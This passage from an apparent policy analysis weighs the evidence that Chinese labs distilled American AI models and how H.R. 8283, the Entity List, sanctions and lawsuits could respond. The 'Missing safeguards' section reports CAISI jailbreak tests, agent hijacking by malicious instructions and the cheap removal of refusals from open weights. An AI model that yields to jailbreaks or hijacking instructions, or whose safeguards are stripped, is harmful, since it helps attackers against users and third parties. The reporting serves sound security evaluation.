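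Moonshot's forecast is evidence about chip limits, and it applies only if the company loses all access to overseas computing. Reuters presents Moonshot and Z.AI as examples of the combined damage from anti-distillation measures and chip limits, but only the Z.AI case bears on distillation. The evidence for that link comes from one unnamed person, who qualified it with "partly".

The timing slightly narrows the possible causes of GLM-5.5's delay. The model has about 3 trillion parameters and would have needed months of training. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, so it cannot explain much of a delay that was already apparent a week later. However, operators of overseas data centres may have turned Chinese customers away earlier, in anticipation of the rule. Models also run late for ordinary reasons. For example, Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's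 V4 was delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a way to separate the two causes, in comments that Lin reported. He expects blocked extraction to slow post-training, and therefore intermediate releases that build on an existing model, while limits on computing should slow the pre-training of new flagships. By that reasoning, Z.AI's releases are evidence against a large effect from blocking, because it released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model, on 23 November while its flagship was late. GLM-5.4 may still have come out later or weaker than Z.AI intended.

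A better test would compare skills within one company. Suppose that before October a developer's models gained 6 points a quarter on agentic coding, which its extraction campaign targeted, and 4 points on translation, which the campaign ignored. Afterwards they gain 2 points a quarter on coding and 3 on translation. Chip limits should slow both skills, so the 1-point drop in translation's quarterly gain estimates their effect. Coding's quarterly gain dropped by 4 points, and the remaining 3 points would be the effect of blocking. The test works only if chip limits affect both skills about equally and the developer doesn't move staff from one to the other. It also needs several releases before and after the change, which nobody will have before the middle of 2027.

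### Lost revenue

Extraction can bring a model's owner money at first, because distillers pay for what they take unless they use stolen cards or free credits. The loss comes later, if customers choose the copy over the original. Just Security argues that American developers recover billions in training costs through subscriptions and API fees, and that copies undermine this by giving the same capabilities away. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar point from the White House memorandum, that the copies "appear" to match American models at a fraction of the cost. The word "appear" matters because a copy that matches the original on benchmarks may do worse in daily use, and then it takes fewer customers.

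The joint House report contains the best evidence that customers are switching. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good. They also found much of this use hard to track. An Airbnb engineer who picks Qwen because it is cheap might have picked it even if there had been no extraction, so adoption alone is weak evidence of loss.

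To estimate the loss, a review could first measure how much spending has moved from American models to students accused of extraction, which surveys and cloud hosts' billing records could show. It could then estimate how many of the customers who switched would have stayed if the student had been as weak as the counterfactual model. Blind trials with the two versions from the experiment described earlier would give a rough answer. If $500 million had moved and a fifth of the customers would have stayed, the American models' owners would have lost $100 million because of the extraction.

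The economy as a whole would lose less than the owners. If those customers now pay $20 million for the Chinese models, American businesses have saved $80 million. A finding for Congress should include both that saving and any research the owners gave up because they earned less. The lost research could be worth more than the saving, and it is much harder to measure.

### Weakened chip controls

The United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Extraction lets a Chinese developer use some of the American capacity, because Claude's answers come from chips that the developer could not legally buy. Lambert considers a banned API account far easier to get than tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

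The February campaigns probably borrowed little computing. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, 32 billion tokens take about 8,900 chip-hours, or 0.3 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Lambert's higher figure of 400 billion tokens would take about 111,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent. The saving in research is more important, because a developer with a good teacher model needs fewer experiments to find out which training data works, and failed experiments use computing too.

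The review could measure the value of the extraction in computing saved rather than money. It would train one copy of an open-weight model on a teacher model's answers and another by reinforcement learning alone, then compare the chip-hours each needed to reach the same score on a coding test. If the second copy needed three times as many, extraction would have offset a good part of the export controls' effect on that skill. The ratio would not apply to pre-training, where chips matter most. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips to finish V4, according to Lawfare, and Moonshot expects to slow down without overseas data centres. Both are signs that the controls still restrict companies that also distil.

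### Military use

Some military researchers in China have themselves trained models on the outputs of American ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media.

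These cases are well documented, but the gain in each was probably small. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the cheapest model in its family. By 2025 a free open-weight model could have summarised the code just as well. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, the source of many of the papers, claims more broadly that models built partly by distilling Western ones are in use for military and public security purposes. A paper shows that somebody built a system, but not whether a unit relies on it. Intelligence agencies should know more about that than academics do.

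The armed forces can also use a commercial model whose developer extracted answers earlier. A CSET study cited by IAPS examined more than 9,000 military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the army was seeking AI for its operations, including DeepSeek models. SCSP finds documented state use of, or research with, DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The strongest evidence of military use therefore concerns DeepSeek, whose campaign against Claude was by far the smallest of the three that Anthropic disclosed in February. OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek may matter more here, but the published parts don't include volumes.

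To measure the harm, the review would start with systems the Chinese military has in service, identify the model in each, and check whether its developer had trained it before or after a known extraction campaign. Evaluators could then test two experimental versions, one trained with the extracted data and one without, on the same tasks, such as sorting intercepted messages or finding flaws in software. If both versions could do the tasks, the extraction had added little to that system, however much it had raised the model's benchmark scores.

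### Missing safeguards

Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or hacking. The most cited evidence comes from tests of several DeepSeek models by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With a common jailbreaking technique, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that turned them away from the user's task.

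CAISI's results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that extraction weakened them. DeepSeek might have put just as little effort into refusals if it had written all its own training data. Distillation can also pass restrictions on, since a student model trained on Claude's refusals will learn to refuse. Anthropic found accounts linked to DeepSeek using Claude for a different kind of restriction, writing censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

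Open weights matter more than distillation here because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals out of it. The joint House report puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars. Extraction can make a model more capable, which increases the danger. According to the same report, NIST rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. An American developer judged that it could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If Claude's answers brought Zhipu's model forward by two months, companies had two months less to repair their software before anyone could download the model.

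A review could run CAISI's jailbreak and cyber tests on both experimental versions. Comparing their refusals would show how extraction affected safeguards, and comparing how many working exploits they produced would show how it affected the danger they pose. The review could also examine actual damage, such as the breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October that the House report describes. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Investigators could rebuild the banks' systems in a laboratory and repeat the attack with older open-weight models. If the attack still worked, the breaches would be poor evidence of harm from extraction.

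## What the findings can be used for, and how much proof that takes

The government can report a finding of extraction to Congress, name the company publicly, restrict its trade or take it to court. Each use has its own test, and a finding strong enough for a report can be far too weak to convince a jury.

| Use | Test | Who decides | What the accused company can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | None in the bill | Lead department | The unclassified part, if anyone publishes it |
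| AI Model Extraction Attackers List | None in the bill, beyond an identified attack in the past year | Lead department | Whatever the department publishes |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts | Committee of four or five departments, by majority | Usually a short published reason |
| Blocking sanctions | In Treasury's practice, reason to believe that the company meets the criteria | President, usually through the Treasury | The unclassified record, afterwards |
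| Civil suit | More likely than not | Judge or jury | All the evidence used against it |
| Criminal trial | Beyond reasonable doubt | Unanimous jury | All the evidence used against it |

In the earlier example, investigators put the probability that Company A directed a campaign at about 0.81. That is more than enough for a report that states its uncertainty in the intelligence agencies' standard terms, and it would probably satisfy the tests for the Entity List and for sanctions. Courts refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but judges in surveys have tended to set it at around 90 per cent, so a jury should acquit.

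In a civil suit, the probability may be lower than 0.81, because the court may not hear everything the investigators know. They were 85 per cent sure that the operator worked for Company A. If this depends partly on an intercepted message that the NSA will not release, and they would be only 60 per cent sure without it, the probability that Company A directed the campaign falls to 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. A model owner who sued would then win barely instead of comfortably, and a slightly weaker case would lose.

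### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and people who need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology covered by the export regulations. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that Commerce reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial.

The regulations allow a listing when there is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. The quoted phrase also appears in the Supreme Court's 1968 test for when police may stop somebody in the street, which requires less evidence than an arrest. A rumour about a laboratory would not justify a listing, but account records tying its staff to a few thousand false accounts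 probably would, even without evidence about training.

The test also covers companies that pose a significant risk of becoming involved. On 23 November 2026 Commerce filed a rule that added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six others to the list, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that Commerce did not claim any diversion had occurred. Commerce could probably list a distiller on similar grounds today, without H.R. 8283.

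Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop extraction. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the Zhipu campaign that Anthropic reported came about 17 months later. The listing restricts what Americans may export to Zhipu, but a transfer station in Shenzhen can still sell it Claude's answers. FDD Action argues that the bill's penalties would outweigh what attackers gain. The Zhipu case is evidence against that claim when the listing is the only penalty, though the company might have advanced faster without the restrictions.

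### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the company. H.R. 8283 would let the president impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which requires a declared national emergency. Many sanctions bills waive that requirement, but this one does not. The president could probably rely on the emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking, or declare a new one.

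Judges give the government wide latitude in these cases, and the 1977 act lets it show classified evidence to the judge alone. The legal test is therefore not much harder than the one for the Entity List, although the consequences are more severe, including for Americans. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anyone can download Moonshot's published weights, and a legal exemption for "informational materials" might protect those who do. But the House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and an American company could not sign one with a sanctioned developer.

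The Congressional Budget Office expects the cost to American businesses to fall well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a federal mandate on the private sector counts as large. It assumes the bill will affect very few companies. The estimate could still be badly wrong if one of them were Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York.

### Lawsuits and prosecutions

Maldonado thinks the two most obvious statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, are probably inadequate against coordinated, industrial-scale extraction. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a person who uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not break the computer fraud law. A laboratory in Dubai that opened an account honestly and then trained on the model's answers would have a good defence under that law, but a weaker one if it had been banned and returned under a false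 name.

Trade secrets law expressly permits reverse engineering, so a distiller could say in its defence that it was reverse engineering the model. The closest precedent against that defence is a 2020 federal appeals court ruling on life-insurance quotes. Compulife, a software company, published quotes that anyone could look up, and a hacker working for its competitors used an automated program to collect more than 43 million of them. The court ruled that taking so many by such means could be theft of a trade secret, even though each quote was public. An American model owner could argue that collecting millions of Claude's answers is similar, but no appeals court has decided that question for a language model.

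Ordinary fraud is easier to prove. A prosecutor who charges a reseller with using stolen cards has to establish who used the cards and what the reseller knew, but not that anyone trained a model. The strongest criminal cases may therefore be against account suppliers who know little about AI. Prosecutors could also indict a laboratory's engineers on probable cause without expecting a trial. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking in 2014 and has never brought them before a court.

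### Which attacks each penalty covers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets different time limits for its three penalties. Suppose again that the president had signed it on 20 December 2026 and that the assessment finished on the last permitted day, 18 June 2027.

**Sanctions** could apply to any attacker or account provider identified under matter 1, however old the conduct. For example, DeepSeek could be sanctioned for answers it collected in 2024.

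**The public list** would cover only those who had conducted or directed an attack in the past year, so the cut-off would be about 18 June 2026. Going by the dates Anthropic has published, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu could appear, because their campaigns ran into July. Xiaomi's ended in April 2026 and StepFun's early that year, so neither could appear without evidence of a later attack. The bill would also list "specific individuals", who could include a junior engineer whose name Anthropic found in request metadata.

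The **Entity List** provision is the strangest because it requires a committee to vote by day 210 (18 July 2027) on companies identified through routine monitoring of attacks that occur after the assessment is complete. If Moonshot attacked on 1 July, Commerce would have 17 days to detect the attack, attribute it and hold the vote. Finishing the assessment early would leave more time, such as 110 days if it were completed on day 100.

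The bill would not require a vote on any campaign now on the public record, though an old attack discovered late might count as one of the "material changes" that Commerce must also monitor. The bill requires no further votes after day 210.

This looks like a drafting error, because FDD Action says the attackers identified in the assessment are eligible for the Entity List. Later texts have not corrected it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) moved the assessment to Commerce and removed a requirement that the president impose sanctions through the Secretary of State, but neither it nor the House's June text changed the timing. Congress could fix the problem by making the Entity List clause cover everyone the sanctions clause covers.

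Until then, the committee can use its ordinary listing power to vote on any company at any time. But a vote does not guarantee a listing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, and that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The same could happen under H.R. 8283, which requires only a determination of whether a company "should be" added. A separate bill on speeding up Entity List decisions passed committee 44–0 on the same day as H.R. 8283, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

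### Evidence the government cannot publish

Much of the best evidence will be secret, either because it is intelligence or because the model owner that supplied it has not agreed to publication. The owner can withhold its evidence from the public list but not the accused company's name, so the list could name a company without showing any evidence against it.

The permission rule protects only owners. A cloud host or payment firm that gives the department its records has no such protection under the bill and would have to rely on general laws about trade secrets in government files. That gives these firms a reason to withhold their records, although the records are the best check on owners' claims.

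The department can sometimes replace secret evidence with evidence it can publish. If an intercept shows that a laboratory in Hangzhou trained on Claude's answers, investigators might confirm this from a paper by the laboratory's staff, or from markers that anyone can test for in the published weights. The public finding would then rest on that evidence, and the intercept would serve only to guide the search. If the department finds no evidence it can publish about a company, it could name the company in the annex and leave it off the public list.

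### Accusations from competitors

The public list would probably rest largely on accusations by competitors of the listed companies. Maldonado warns that this could harm organisations the government wrongly identifies and would invite legal challenges abroad. She wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name, with classified sources and methods protected.

The usual reply is that disclosure teaches evaders how to avoid detection. If the department revealed that it had caught a company through a shared payment card, every other operator would buy more cards.

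The reply is right about methods but does not justify withholding everything. A summary could give the campaign's dates, the number of requests, the models queried, the route under the bill, and whether any record holder that does not compete with the accused had confirmed the finding. It would leave out the card numbers, addresses and classifier settings. Operators would learn little more from it, because Anthropic has already published volumes and dates for several campaigns, and the September advisory lists usage patterns that owners should watch for.

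The department should also send each company its draft entry and allow perhaps 30 days for a reply. A reply that explained the traffic would prevent a mistaken listing. Advance notice is a bad idea before sanctions, because the company could move its money, but the public list does not freeze assets, so a warning would carry much less risk. The company could also use the 30 days to delete files, but most of those are in China, where American investigators cannot get them anyway.

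### How a company gets off a list

The bill provides no procedure for removing a name from the Attackers List. It limits the list to attacks in the past year but allows publication "for up to 5 years". A company that stopped its attacks in July 2026 might come off the list after a year or stay on it until 2032, depending on how the department reads the two time limits.

A company on the Entity List can ask the committee in writing to remove it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The company has little recourse in court, because the export control law exempts these decisions from the statute under which judges ordinarily review agencies' reasoning. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to take Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, off the list while its lawsuit continued.

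Xiaomi's case shows that ordinary court review can block a designation when the evidence is weak. In January 2021 the Defense Department named the phone maker as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Xiaomi sued. The department's evidence was mainly the company's investment in 5G and AI and an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received for service to the state. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that about 500 entrepreneurs had won the same award, including one in the infant formula business. He found the evidence inadequate and suspended the restrictions in March, and the department agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from its list.

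Other companies have had mixed results challenging the Pentagon list that replaced that one. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, lost in July 2025. Alibaba won a first ruling in late October 2026, when a federal judge blocked certain Pentagon restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, which cites Reuters.

A company on the Attackers List could probably use Xiaomi's argument, because H.R. 8283 has no exemption from ordinary review. It would first have to persuade a judge that the listing had legal consequences, because the Attackers List by itself forbids nothing, whereas Xiaomi faced an investment ban. Constitutional claims are open mainly to companies with property or a presence in the United States. In 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company with wind-farm projects in Oregon, had a right to see and answer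 the unclassified evidence against it. A laboratory with no American office or assets would struggle to claim the same right.

### Who has been listed by December 2026

SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threat on 21 July. Two days later, he wrote on X that when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses into theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's, according to The Straits Times.

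No company appears to have been listed or sanctioned for distillation by early December. Several of the accused have faced other measures, or come close, for other reasons:

| Company | Measure | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Entity List, October 2019 | Surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | AI research that helps China's military |
| DeepSeek | Entity List addition approved but held back, as reported in June 2026 | Support for China's military and intelligence services |
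| Alibaba | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Support for China's military |
| Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | Entity List, November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

*The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) gives the reason DeepSeek was nearly listed. Apex was not listed as punishment for copying Claude. Alibaba, which owns Apex, says the company has never diverted chips and has promised to use "all legal avenues", according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

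A shortage of proof probably does not explain the lack of listings. The government was confident enough to name six companies in September, and the standard of proof for the Entity List is low. Diplomacy seems to have held back the DeepSeek listing, since Presidents Trump and Xi had meetings in September and November that a listing could have disrupted. Departments can also be slow. The Megaspeed inquiry began in 2024, and Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay because it "had the pen". A better assessment would do little to remove either obstacle.

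Congress may also restrict Chinese models without proving extraction. The November House report recommends banning them from federal systems and federal contract work. That ban would depend on where the developer is based, so it would cover models from a Chinese company that had never queried Claude.

### Help for model owners

Matter 7 covers how the government is helping owners detect and deter attacks and punish attackers. By December the answer could include the September advisory, the Chengdu talks and any private warnings agencies have given. The bill would add a reporting channel and a public guide to good practice, and the AI Cyber Defense Act would add voluntary standards from NIST. Maldonado wants those standards to cover detection, limits on abusive API use and forensic work to attribute attacks.

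The bill's text only lets model owners send information to Commerce, although the Congressional Budget Office describes it as requiring Commerce to share information about threats with them. The reporting channel may therefore be less useful than that description suggests. Suppose the NSA learns that a server in Tokyo forwards requests for a laboratory in Beijing. Anthropic could block the server in minutes, but the reporting provision doesn't require anyone to tell it. Congress could add a duty to pass on such warnings within, say, 72 hours, once the collecting agency has removed anything that reveals its source.

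The budget is also small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the platforms and reports would need the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. That is enough staff to pass on warnings and compile an annual update but not to audit several companies' logs, though intelligence agencies and the FBI would presumably do some of the auditing with their own staff.

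Insiders could help more than another list of warning signs would. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would reward people who report export control violations. A former Moonshot engineer might qualify for reporting illegal chip purchases, but probably not for reporting false Claude accounts unless Congress extended the rewards to model extraction.

### A strategy with allies

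Which countries matter most depends on what Washington wants from them. Maldonado suggests agreeing on common norms with Britain, Japan, Canada and France because they have leading AI industries. Singapore and Malaysia may matter more as sources of evidence, since resellers, payment accounts and data centres can be located there. Moonshot has also stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times, so European governments may soon be able to ask data-centre operators what they are hosting.

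Allies have done little in public about extraction, and none appears to have named or penalised a company for it. Several acted against DeepSeek in early 2025 on other grounds. Italy blocked its app over data protection, South Korea suspended new downloads for similar reasons, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices as a security risk. No foreign agency signed the September advisory, although agencies from 12 other countries had joined an American advisory on Chinese hacking of telephone networks in August 2025. Washington may not have asked for signatures this time, or allies may have wanted more evidence.

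Allies have reasons to hesitate. Distillation itself is legal, and European Union law generally lets people study a product they have obtained lawfully unless a valid contract forbids it. France might also ask why it should help defend Claude and GPT when H.R. 8283 does not protect closed models from the French developer Mistral. Washington could offer to treat extraction from allied companies' models the same way, but that would require changing the bill's definition of an owner.

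Requests for records will be more effective if they concern fraud. Police in Singapore can investigate stolen payment cards or false identity documents under their own law, whatever their government's position on distillation, and the reseller's seized database may reveal which laboratories were its customers. Police would have much less legal basis to investigate a breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

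Washington should therefore share the evidence for one well-documented campaign with two or three allies before it asks for a joint statement, and let their analysts try to reach the same conclusion. If they do, the finding no longer rests only on American companies and agencies. If they cannot, the department will find out before it publishes the name.
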